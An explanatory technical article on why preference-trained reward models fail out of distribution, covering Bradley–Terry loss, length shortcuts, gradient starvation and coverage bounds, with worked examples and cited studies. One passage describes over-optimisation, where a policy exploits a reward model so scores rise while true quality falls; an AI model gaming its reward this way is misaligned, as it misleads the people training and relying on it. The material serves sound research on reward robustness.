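# Why reward models trained on easy, in-distribution examples can generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations

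## Reward models, and what "easy" and "unfamiliar" mean

A reward model, usually built from a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these scores to train other language models and to choose among the responses those models produce. They train the reward model on a collection of human judgements, then use it to score responses that nobody has judged, many of which look different from anything in the collection. A reward model can rank its training examples almost perfectly, and new examples of the same kind nearly as well, and still misjudge unfamiliar ones. Easy training examples may make this worse, though there is also evidence that they sometimes help.

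### How a reward model is made

Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but no such check exists for advice on a difficult letter to a landlord. People struggle to score answers consistently, but they find it fairly easy to say which of two is better. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the safer or more accurate of two.

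Training a reward model starts with preference pairs. A labeller (a contractor, a subject expert or another AI model) reads a prompt with two responses and marks the preferred one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones.

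Most developers make "score higher" precise with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score. The sigmoid function maps a difference of zero to 50% and a large positive difference to nearly 100%. Training minimises a loss, which is the average over all training pairs of

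loss = −log P(chosen preferred)

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. The chosen response recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water, and the rejected one recommends ironing it. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.69. If training widens the difference to 5, the loss falls to 0.007, and further training on the pair barely changes the model.

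Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss. As Zhao notes, the zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and a raw score of 2.0 is not an absolute measure of how good a response is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising this loss recovers the true preference probabilities when labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry form and the reward model is flexible enough to express them. The proof covers only pairs of responses compared in the training data.

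Developers can use a trained reward model without training anything else. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several responses to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest score. They can also use the scores to train the model that writes the responses, usually called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from its starting point, partly because they trust the reward model only near the responses it was trained on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), adds a third use, which is filtering machine-written training data. In each case the reward model has to score responses that are not in the labelled collection.

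### What a held-out test can reveal

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so a small margin counts as much as a large one.

Calibration is the match between a reward model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated reward model gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred, labellers should prefer that response about 80% of the time. An accurate reward model can still be poorly calibrated. For example, multiplying every score by ten would turn the wine-stain pair's scores of 2.0 and 0.5 into 20 and 5. The rankings and accuracy would stay the same, but the model's confidence on that pair would rise from 82% to more than 99.9999%.

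To estimate either quantity, developers normally hold back some of the pairs they collected and test the reward model on those. This catches memorisation, since a reward model that had only stored its training pairs would do no better than chance on new ones. It also shows whether the reward model has learned the patterns in that source. It cannot show which patterns relate to quality and which are quirks of the source, because the held-out pairs contain the same quirks.

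Testing a reward model on data from a second source can show how well it generalises. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness. Its accuracy was 79.34% on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, but 73.50% on UltraFeedback and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, two other collections about helpfulness.

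The drop of 18 points on Anthropic Helpful overstates the failure, because that collection is hard for any reward model to predict. When Le and colleagues trained the same base model on Anthropic Helpful's own pairs, it reached only 72.64% there, so training on the wrong source lowered the score by about 12 points. The same comparison for UltraFeedback gives a loss of about 4 points. The average loss was 5.22 points over all their combinations of source and target, which included harmlessness collections and a second family of models. A good deal of what the reward models learned therefore carried over, but how much depended heavily on the target. The held-out score was 79.34% whether the target was Anthropic Helpful or UltraFeedback, so it could not show which loss would be larger.

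Accuracy therefore always depends on the distribution of prompts and responses used to measure it. Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy so that it can't be calculated without specifying a test distribution.

### Three meanings of "easy"

Papers on easy and hard preference data use the words for at least three different properties.

A **large-gap pair** is easy because one response is plainly better. For example, when someone asks for a pancake recipe, one response lists ingredients and steps, and the other is a paragraph about car insurance. The preference gap, which many papers call the margin, is how much better the chosen response is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap means more agreement among labellers. A gap of 2.9 means that about 95 labellers in 100 would pick the same response, and a gap of 0.2 means that about 55 would. Even a fatal error therefore produces a small gap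 if most labellers overlook it.

An **easy task** is a prompt that is easy to answer correctly, however much the two responses differ in quality. For example, "What is 17 + 25?" is an easy task even if both responses give 42 and one is only slightly curter, which makes the preference between them close to random.

A **cue-aligned pair** is easy because a surface feature indicates which response is better. For example, if the better of two answers about a medicine's side effects is three times as long and neatly bulleted, a person who could not read the language would still choose correctly. A reward model may then learn the feature as a shortcut, which is something that predicts the training labels but isn't what makes a response good. In Zhao's example, annotators prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and the reward model learns to score length.

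Such a cue works better in some collections than in others. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a collection about harmlessness. A reward model that always picked the longer response would do better than chance on Anthropic Helpful and much worse than chance on RAIL.

These properties vary independently. A mathematical olympiad problem is hard for nearly everyone, but if one response solves it and the other reads "The answer is purple", a labeller who knows no mathematics can pick the better one. The table gives other combinations.

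| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Task | Gap | Is the longer response better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | "42" | A paragraph about car insurance | Easy | Large | No |
| 17 + 25 | "17 + 25 = 42" | "42" | Easy | Small | Yes |
| Olympiad problem | A correct solution | "The answer is purple" | Hard | Large | Yes |
| Olympiad problem | A correct solution | An equally long solution with a slip in the algebra | Hard | Small, if labellers miss the slip | Length gives no hint |

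The distinction matters because each property raises a different worry. Large-gap pairs may teach only coarse distinctions. Zhao argues that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a reward model about format or refusals but not subtle truthfulness. However, labels for pairs that are too similar are noisy and expensive. Large gaps also have a statistical advantage, which Pukdee and colleagues make precise. A reward model with moderate errors still orders a widely separated pair correctly. An error of half a point in the score difference cannot reverse a gap of 3, but it can reverse a gap of 0.2.

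A reward model trained on easy tasks may not be able to extend its skill at judging simple answers to complicated ones. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports mixed results. Reward models trained on simpler mathematics lose accuracy on competition problems, but reward models trained on easy problems have helped policies solve harder ones. We can't infer much about large-gap pairs from either result, because a collection of easy problems can contain gaps of every size.

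### Kinds of unfamiliarity

Data are in-distribution when they are collected from the same sources and in the same way as the training data. They are out-of-distribution when they differ in prompts, responses, subject, language or labelling standard, and these differences do not all pose the same problem.

- **New prompts.** Users ask harder questions than the ones in the training data, or word them differently, or write in another language.
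- **New response styles.** The responses come from a different model. Liu and colleagues observe that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, tend to write at greater length.
- **New subjects.** A reward model trained on mathematics has to score answers about law or history, where it may also lack the knowledge to spot a mistake.

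In these cases the distribution of inputs can change while the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. A reward model that had learned this rule and could apply it to the new inputs would still score them accurately.

New labelling standards are harder to deal with, because the rule itself changes (statisticians call this concept shift). Suppose a medical question has two correct answers, one thorough and one brief. Labellers who value completeness choose the first, and those who value brevity choose the second. A reward model that is given only the prompt and the responses ranks them the same way for both groups, so it must be wrong for one of them. More data from the first group would not help the second. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats this as a normal condition of deployment, since culture,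 expertise and tasks change over time, and new annotators may hold preferences absent from training. It proposes a reward model that adapts to a few observed preferences supplied alongside the prompt.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models on diverse preferences, holds correctness fixed and varies only style. The best of 24 reward models reached 69.97% accuracy on pairs of responses, but only 49.27% when the right response had to outscore every rival in a larger set. These scores probably reflect small differences between responses as well as unfamiliar standards. Results were worst on the reasoning questions. *RMGAP* attributes this to mathematics and code leaving little room for stylistic variation, which makes the responses in a pair hard to tell apart.

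Outside controlled experiments, several things usually change at once. In HelpSteer3, prompts average 565 tokens (word fragments) and preferred responses average 389. In Anthropic Helpful, the averages are 162 and 56. The labels also differ. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, Anthropic Helpful has simple two-way human choices, and UltraFeedback derives its labels from GPT-4 ratings. Le and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the loss of accuracy to any single cause.

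Using the reward model also creates unfamiliar inputs. Its training pairs contain responses from an early policy, but training against the reward model changes the policy and therefore its responses, even if the prompts stay the same. Zhao defines a generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the responses in the original comparisons and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. If this goes far enough, it leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

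### Coverage, and the question stated exactly

Coverage is how well the training comparisons span the differences between responses that matter where the reward model is used. Pukdee and colleagues describe it similarly and define a numerical measure of it called connectivity.

The definition refers to differences because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. A collection can therefore be full of relevant text and still have poor coverage. Suppose it contains a million medical answers, some accurate and some not, but the two answers in each pair are always equally accurate and differ only in politeness. Those pairs provide plenty of evidence on how to score politeness but no direct evidence on how to score accuracy. A reward model could predict held-out preferences from this collection very well and still be useless for choosing between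 a true answer and a false one when both are polite.

Coverage is also distinct from difficulty. A set of large-gap pairs might compare good responses with rude, off-topic, false or dangerous ones, and so cover many kinds of difference, while the responses in a set of small-gap pairs might differ only slightly in tone. Comparing an "easy" training set with a "hard" one can therefore mislead if the two also differ in coverage.

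Zhao writes the general problem as a sum:

error on the new distribution = error on the training distribution + cost of the change

The equation is true by definition, since the last term is whatever is left over. Ordinary training and held-out testing deal with the first term on the right. The second can be large if the training data doesn't cover the new cases, the new labels follow a different rule, or the reward model relies on a shortcut that worked only at the source. The question is then when a reward model that ranks held-out pairs from its own source well will also rank pairs from a given new distribution well. A further question is how the answer depends on the gaps, tasks and cues in the model's training pairs, and on the differences those pairs cover.

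## Why a perfect fit can leave the reward undetermined

A small example shows how a reward model can rank every training pair correctly and still learn the wrong thing. Suppose responses differ in only two ways, quality and length, and the reward model is

score = a × quality + b × length

Training has to find the weights a and b. Suppose also that every training pair is cue-aligned in the same way, with the chosen response better by 1 and longer by 3. The score difference on every pair is then a + 3b, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly whenever that sum is positive.

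Many weights pass this test. The weights (1, 0) reward only quality, (0, 1) reward only length, and (−1, 1) penalise quality. All three rank every training pair correctly, along with any held-out pairs of the same kind. More labels would not determine the weights. If 95 labellers in 100 preferred the chosen response, an exact Bradley–Terry fit would require a + 3b to be about 2.9, which infinitely many weights satisfy.

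### Which solution training finds

In practice, the training algorithm determines which of the perfectly fitting rewards the model learns. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Here each step adds a positive multiple of (1, 3), because the two responses in every pair differ by (1, 3). Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3.

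With weights of (1, 3), each training pair has a score difference of 1 + 9 = 10. In a new pair where the better response leads by 1 in quality but is 2 units shorter, the difference is 1 − 6 = −5, so the reward model assigns a probability of more than 99% to the worse response being the better one.

Suppose we add one hard pair to the training set, in which the chosen response is better by 1 and shorter by 1. The weights (1, 3) give it a difference of 1 − 3 = −2, so they no longer fit the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where gradient descent goes next. If a linear model can rank every training pair correctly, its weights tend towards the direction of the maximum-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights, measured by a² + b², that gives every training pair a score difference of at least 1. ("Margin"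 here means the difference in scores, not the preference gap.)

The two kinds of pair impose two conditions:

- easy pairs: a + 3b ≥ 1
- hard pair: a − b ≥ 1

Adding a quarter of the first condition to three quarters of the second cancels b and leaves a ≥ 1. So a² + b² is at least 1, and it equals 1 only at (1, 0), which meets both conditions. The maximum-margin solution therefore depends only on quality, and it ranks the new pair correctly.

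| Weights (a, b) | Easy pair: better by 1, longer by 3 | Hard pair: better by 1, shorter by 1 | New pair: better by 1, shorter by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| (1, 3) | 10 | −2 | −5 |

The repair is harder than this suggests, because the theorem describes a limit, and Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to it shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(number of steps). With 99 easy pairs and one hard one, the limit is still (1, 0), since repeating a pair adds no new condition, but the easy pairs dominate the early steps. If we follow the gradient in small steps, b climbs to about 1.6 and then sinks slowly towards 1.42 (a quarter of the natural logarithm of 297). Because b never reaches zero, length matters less only because a keeps growing. All 100 training pairs are ranked correctly once a passes about 1.6, but the new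 pair stays wrong until a reaches about 3, so a developer who stopped at 100% training accuracy would stop too early.

Hard pairs can also fail to help if the model has some other way to fit them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always gave the right label. A second, the shortcut, was on a scale ten times larger and gave the right label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and fitted the exceptions through the noise, in effect memorising them. The result also applies to a linear reward model, because Bradley–Terry training is the same calculation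 performed on the differences between two responses. A language model has far more than 298 irrelevant features it could use in this way.

### How a working cue slows further learning

The Bradley–Terry loss pushes on each pair in proportion to

1 − sigmoid(score difference)

This factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.018 when the chosen response leads by 4, so the gradient becomes roughly 28 times smaller. This gradient saturation is sensible in itself, since a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin needs little correction. However, the factor depends only on the score difference, not on which feature produced it.

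With only easy pairs in the example, the difference reaches 4 at weights of (0.4, 1.2), and length supplies 3.6 of those 4 points. If the responses had been equally long, the quality weight a would have had to reach 4 to produce the same difference, so the length cue has reduced it to a tenth of that value.

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defines it and proves a version of it for simplified neural networks. When two features are coupled in the training examples, strengthening the dominant one reduces the trained network's response to the other. In one example with two-dimensional data, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network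 ignored one dimension almost entirely. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not make the network use that dimension.

Gradient starvation can also help. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant feature is also the right one at test time. A reward model whose dominant feature was quality would benefit in the same way.

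A second factor makes the updates from hard pairs smaller. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradient for a language model with a linear scoring layer on top. The size of the update to that layer is the saturation factor multiplied by the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. In the quality-and-length example, this distance is √10 (about 3.2) for an easy pair and √2 (about 1.4) for the hard one. Even if the model were equally wrong about both, the hard pair would produce an update less than half as large.

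Xie and colleagues measured this on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same score difference, gradients grew with distance. Pairs about reasoning, where a correct solution and a wrong one may differ by a single error, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Dividing out the distance during training improved accuracy on the reasoning pairs by more than 5% in some settings, which suggests that the weak updates had been limiting accuracy.

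### Why the easy feature wins

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes appeared in different positions. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would have separated the stars from the moons in the original pictures, so the training data did not show which rule the researchers intended.

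Networks tend to learn the simplest of such rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Either half of the image was enough to predict the label, but the digit was easier to learn. Shuffling the digits between images reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on accuracy, which showed that the networks had learned nothing usable from them.

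In another dataset, networks could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature and 100% using the complex ones, but they still relied on the simple one. They also stayed confident when the complex features contradicted it. A reward model that relied on a simple feature in the same way would be badly calibrated on the pairs where that feature is misleading.

How easily a model can extract a feature depends partly on how strongly the input expresses it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease availability and separate it from predictivity, which is how often the feature gives the right label. They built datasets with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut. When they amplified the shortcut enough, networks preferred it even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks relied on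 the shortcut more.

Availability matters in the quality-and-length example too. Suppose we keep the same responses and labels but measure length in units three times as large. The easy pairs now differ by (1, 1), so gradient descent gives quality and length equal weight. The new pair differs by (1, −2/3), so its score difference is +1/3 and the better response scores higher.

### Length in real preference data

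In the example, the chosen response is always the longer one, but in real collections this is true only slightly more often than not. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three collections: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (machine-written dialogues). They trained a reward model on each, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. To measure length bias, they generated eight responses to each prompt and correlated the reward model's scores with the responses' lengths. They then removed pairs from the data until longer and shorter responses won equally often, and trained the reward models again.

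| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The length imbalance in the data is not directly comparable to the correlation with length in the scores, although people often describe a mild imbalance leading to a strong correlation as amplification. WebGPT had the weakest imbalance and the strongest correlation. If labellers' choices were mostly noise and only length predicted them, the best possible reward model would follow length perfectly, even though the longer response won only 55.7% of the time. The WebGPT results look rather like this. The reward model beats the rule "pick the longer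 one" by about six points, and after balancing it does barely better than chance. On Stack, a balanced reward model still reached 61.9% accuracy with almost no dependence on length, so it had learned to use something other than length.

RLCD is harder to explain because balancing barely reduced the correlation, so a surplus of longer winning responses cannot be the whole cause. Length in RLCD may be a proxy for other properties, such as how much detail a response contains.

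Singhal and colleagues also followed individual training pairs through several rounds of training. For most pairs, the reward model continued to give the two responses similar scores. When it ranked a pair confidently, it usually scored the longer response higher, both in the pairs it got right and in those it got wrong. The saturation argument would lead us to expect this if the model learned mostly from a small set of easy pairs in which the preferred response was longer.

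If so, removing those pairs should help. Singhal and colleagues tested this by training only on the data where the first reward model had low confidence, which was roughly half. The correlation with length fell substantially on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three datasets. The easy pairs therefore contributed useful information as well as bias, and they were not the only source of the bias.

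Style had a similar effect on a more recent reward model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a curated preference collection. They tested it on RM-Bench, which rewrites correct and incorrect responses in plainer and richer styles. Accuracy was 87.6% when the correct response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the incorrect response had the richer style. The accuracy on matched styles shows that the model had learned a fair amount about correctness, but it gave style enough weight to often outweigh correctness. Reweighting the training pairs raised the lowest figure to 56.6% but lowered the highest to 73.6%.

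### Rewards that ignore the prompt

Preference data also leave open how much the score should depend on the prompt. In most datasets, a given pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so the loss never requires the ranking to change when the prompt does. A reward model can therefore fit the data by learning which responses tend to win and ignoring the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the part of the score that depends only on the response the "prompt-free reward" in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*.

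Researchers took QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that scores well on standard benchmarks, and replaced the prompts in its training data with other prompts from the same collection. The score differences between the two responses in each pair stayed centred near their original values. If the scores had depended heavily on the prompt, the two responses would usually have scored about equally, because neither would have been relevant to the new prompt.

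Mao and colleagues then built a dataset to penalise this habit. They started from SHP, an open preference collection, and for half of the pairs added a copy with the labels swapped. An extra instruction in the copy's prompt justified the swap. For example, if the longer response had originally won, the new prompt asked for the shortest possible answer. A reward model that took account of the prompt could satisfy both versions. But the score of the one they trained, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fell from 52.0% to 46.4% on RewardBench. Both figures are close to chance, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

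Something similar happens in mathematics, where *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the question generally changed reward models' scores less than deleting steps from the solution. This is partly reasonable, since a worked solution often restates most of the problem, and a garbled or self-contradictory solution is bad whatever the question. But a reward model like this could also give a high score to a coherent solution to a different problem.

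### How far the example carries over

The two-weight model starts with both weights at zero, whereas a reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks facing two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. If pretraining has made quality prominent, the same bias could favour it. Suppose the pretrained representation doubles differences in quality and halves differences in length. The easy pairs become (2, 1.5) and the new pair (2, −1). Gradient descent then gives the new pair a difference of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is correct, without training on any hard pairs. The synthetic experiments on simplicity bias and starvation used untrained networks, so they don't show how often pretraining helps in this way.

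Some indirect evidence suggests that what the loss leaves undetermined is not random. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change when a constant is added to every score for the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether these constants carry information anyway. They pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The selected responses became less helpful for all six reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained only on pairwise preferences.

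So the constants tracked quality even though the pairwise loss did not constrain them, presumably because of what the language model had already learned. They were still far from ideal. In a separate experiment with smaller models, a reward model trained on each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between responses selected a set rated 0.18 points higher than the set selected by a Bradley–Terry model.

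The optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. The maximum-margin theorem covers plain gradient descent on linear models, with only limited extensions to deep networks, and Soudry and colleagues show that the popular optimiser Adam can converge to a different solution. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so on the easy pairs it would move a and b by nearly equal amounts. The new pair would then get 1 − 2 = −1, which is a smaller error but still gives the better response the lower reward.

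The example's least realistic feature is that length perfectly predicts which response wins. In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the shorter response won between 37% and 44% of the time. Real labels also conflict with each other, so usually no weights can rank every pair correctly. In that case, if the pairs vary enough, a linear model's loss has a single best solution, and changing the units of length no longer changes the model's rankings. This probably explains why Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly free of shortcut bias on data with overlapping classes. However, networks with even one hidden layer were biased on the same data, and reward models are much deeper.

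Noise does not generally protect against shortcuts either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that a learned reward could be made worse by noisy preferences, by irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the relevant ones, and by an incomplete view of the situation being judged.

The example also doesn't show that easy pairs should be avoided in general, because the error arose from the chosen response always being longer. If half the chosen responses were longer by 3 and half were shorter by 3, the updates to b would cancel and gradient descent would learn quality alone. A larger quality gap would also help. If the chosen response led by 7 in quality and still by 3 in length, the weights would be in the ratio 7 to 3. The new pair would then get 7 − 6 = +1, so the better response would win even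 though every training pair was easier than before.

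## What the mathematical bounds say about gaps and coverage

Two changes repaired the reward model in the quality-and-length example: making length vary in both directions, and widening the difference in quality. The first improves coverage and the second widens the preference gap. Pukdee and colleagues prove a general result with a separate term for each. It puts a floor under a reward model's accuracy on a given test distribution, and it holds with high probability over the draw of training pairs:

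accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a gap of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

A pair's gap is the difference between its true scores, and D is a constant. We can choose any positive k, so we pick the one that gives the highest floor. Complexity reflects how well the family of reward models could fit random labels, and it shrinks with more training pairs. Connectivity measures coverage.

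A reward model correctly ranks every pair with a gap of at least k if its error in the score difference is below k. The share of pairs with errors of k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k², so such errors are rare when the mean squared error is small. This bound depends on the mean squared error on test pairs, but training controls it only on training pairs. Up to a constant, the test error is at most the training error divided by connectivity.

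Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 1, half have a gap of at least 2, and the limit on the mean squared test error is 0.05. Taking k = 1 gives an accuracy floor of 90% − 5% = 85%. If connectivity were ten times lower, the limit would be 0.5, and the floor would be 40% with k = 1 and 37.5% with k = 2. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee for this reward model.

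The first term counts gaps in the test pairs, and the training pairs affect the floor only through the second term. The theorem therefore implies that a test full of large-gap pairs is easier to pass, but not that training on large-gap pairs improves accuracy.

### How connectivity works

To calculate connectivity, take any two reward models from the family and compare their score differences on the training pairs. Then compare the two models on the test distribution and form the ratio

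mean squared disagreement on training pairs / variance of their disagreement on test responses

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio across any two models in the family. It is zero if two of those models agree on every training pair but disagree on the test distribution.

For linear reward models, connectivity has a direct formula based on the difference in features between the two responses in each training pair. If the features are uncorrelated on the test distribution and each has a variance of 1, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of these differences, computed without subtracting their mean. This eigenvalue is the average squared difference along the direction in which the training pairs differ least.

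In the quality-and-length example, every easy pair differs by (1, 3). The matrix has rows (1, 3) and (3, 9), and its eigenvalues are 10 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction (3, −1), so moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the score difference on any easy pair.

Mixing in equal numbers of the hard pair, (1, −1), changes the rows to (1, 1) and (1, 5). The smallest eigenvalue is then 3 − √5, or about 0.76. Other mixtures give other values:

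| Training pairs, as (difference in quality, difference in length) | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All (1, 3) | 0 |
| 99% (1, 3) and 1% (1, −1) | 0.016 |
| Half (1, 3) and half (1, −1) | 0.76 |
| Half (1, 3) and half (1, −3) | 1 |
| Half (7, 3) and half (7, −3) | 9 |

The last row has both the largest gaps and the best coverage. Adding one hard pair to 99 easy ones raises connectivity only slightly above zero, and the second term of the bound is almost 50 times larger than with an equal mixture.

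The word "connectivity" comes from a simpler case, in which a reward model stores a separate score for each response to a single prompt. The responses can be drawn as a network of points, with a link between any two that labellers compared. Connectivity depends on how hard it is to cut this network in two. Suppose responses A and B are good, and C and D are bad. If labellers compare all six pairs equally often, connectivity is 2.67. If they compare only the four large-gap pairs, each a good response against a bad one, it is 2, which is nearly as good as the full set. If they compare only the small-gap pairs, A with B and C with D, it is 0. Nothing then links the good responses to the bad ones, so the comparisons can't show the most important distinction, that A and B are better than C and D.

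### Why very large gaps carry less information

In the good-against-bad set, labellers never compare A with B directly, so the reward model has to infer their order from how often each beats C. If A's reward is 5 higher than C's and B's is 4 higher, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labellers will prefer A to C 99.3% of the time and B to C 98.2%. It would take about 760 comparisons of each kind for that difference to reach twice its standard error. About 15 direct comparisons of A with B would give equally strong evidence.

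This cost is hidden in the complexity term, which contains the factor 1/c, where

c = sigmoid(G) × (1 − sigmoid(G))

and G is the largest score difference that the family of reward models allows. For G = 2, c is 0.105. For G = 10, it is 0.000045, which makes the second term of the bound more than 2,000 times larger. The cause is the same flattening of the sigmoid that produces gradient saturation. The label on a large-gap pair reveals little about the exact size of the gap, and a reward model needs that size to infer the order of responses that labellers never compared.

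### Tests on synthetic data

Pukdee and colleagues tested the two terms on synthetic data. They drew 16 random vectors, used them as both prompts and responses, and defined the true reward with a small neural network. They then trained a network of the same design on simulated preferences and measured how often it ordered pairs of responses correctly.

The first experiment replaced each prompt's true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Networks learned the evenly spaced scores more accurately. The advantage was greatest on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and it shrank as the number of training pairs grew. Because the new spacing widened the gaps in both training and test data, the result fits the theorem but does not show that large-gap training pairs help on a small-gap test.

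The second experiment kept the true reward fixed and varied the rejected responses from very bad to very good. It drew them with probability proportional to exp(α × score), for values of α from −16 to 16.

| α | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.033 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

Very easy and very hard rejected responses both lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

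The left end of the table doesn't test large-gap pairs, in which excellent responses are set against terrible ones. For the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model with the intended reward, the chosen responses must have probabilities proportional to exp((α + 1) × score). At α = −16, the chosen responses are therefore almost as bad as the rejected ones, and at α = 16 both are excellent. Connectivity probably collapses at the two ends because the pairs use only a few of the 16 responses. It peaks at α = −0.5, where chosen responses lean towards high scores exactly as much as rejected ones lean towards low scores. So the experiment shows that sampling from a narrow band of quality lowers connectivity.

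In a third experiment, the researchers multiplied all the true scores by a constant. A small constant gave small gaps and high connectivity, while a large one gave large gaps and low connectivity. They then chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This raised connectivity at every scale, but the better coverage improved accuracy only when the gaps were already large.

### Four real collections

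Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real preference data. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different collection, by adding a linear scoring layer to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and leaving the language model unchanged. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Two of the training collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, emphasise safety.

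| Training collection | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

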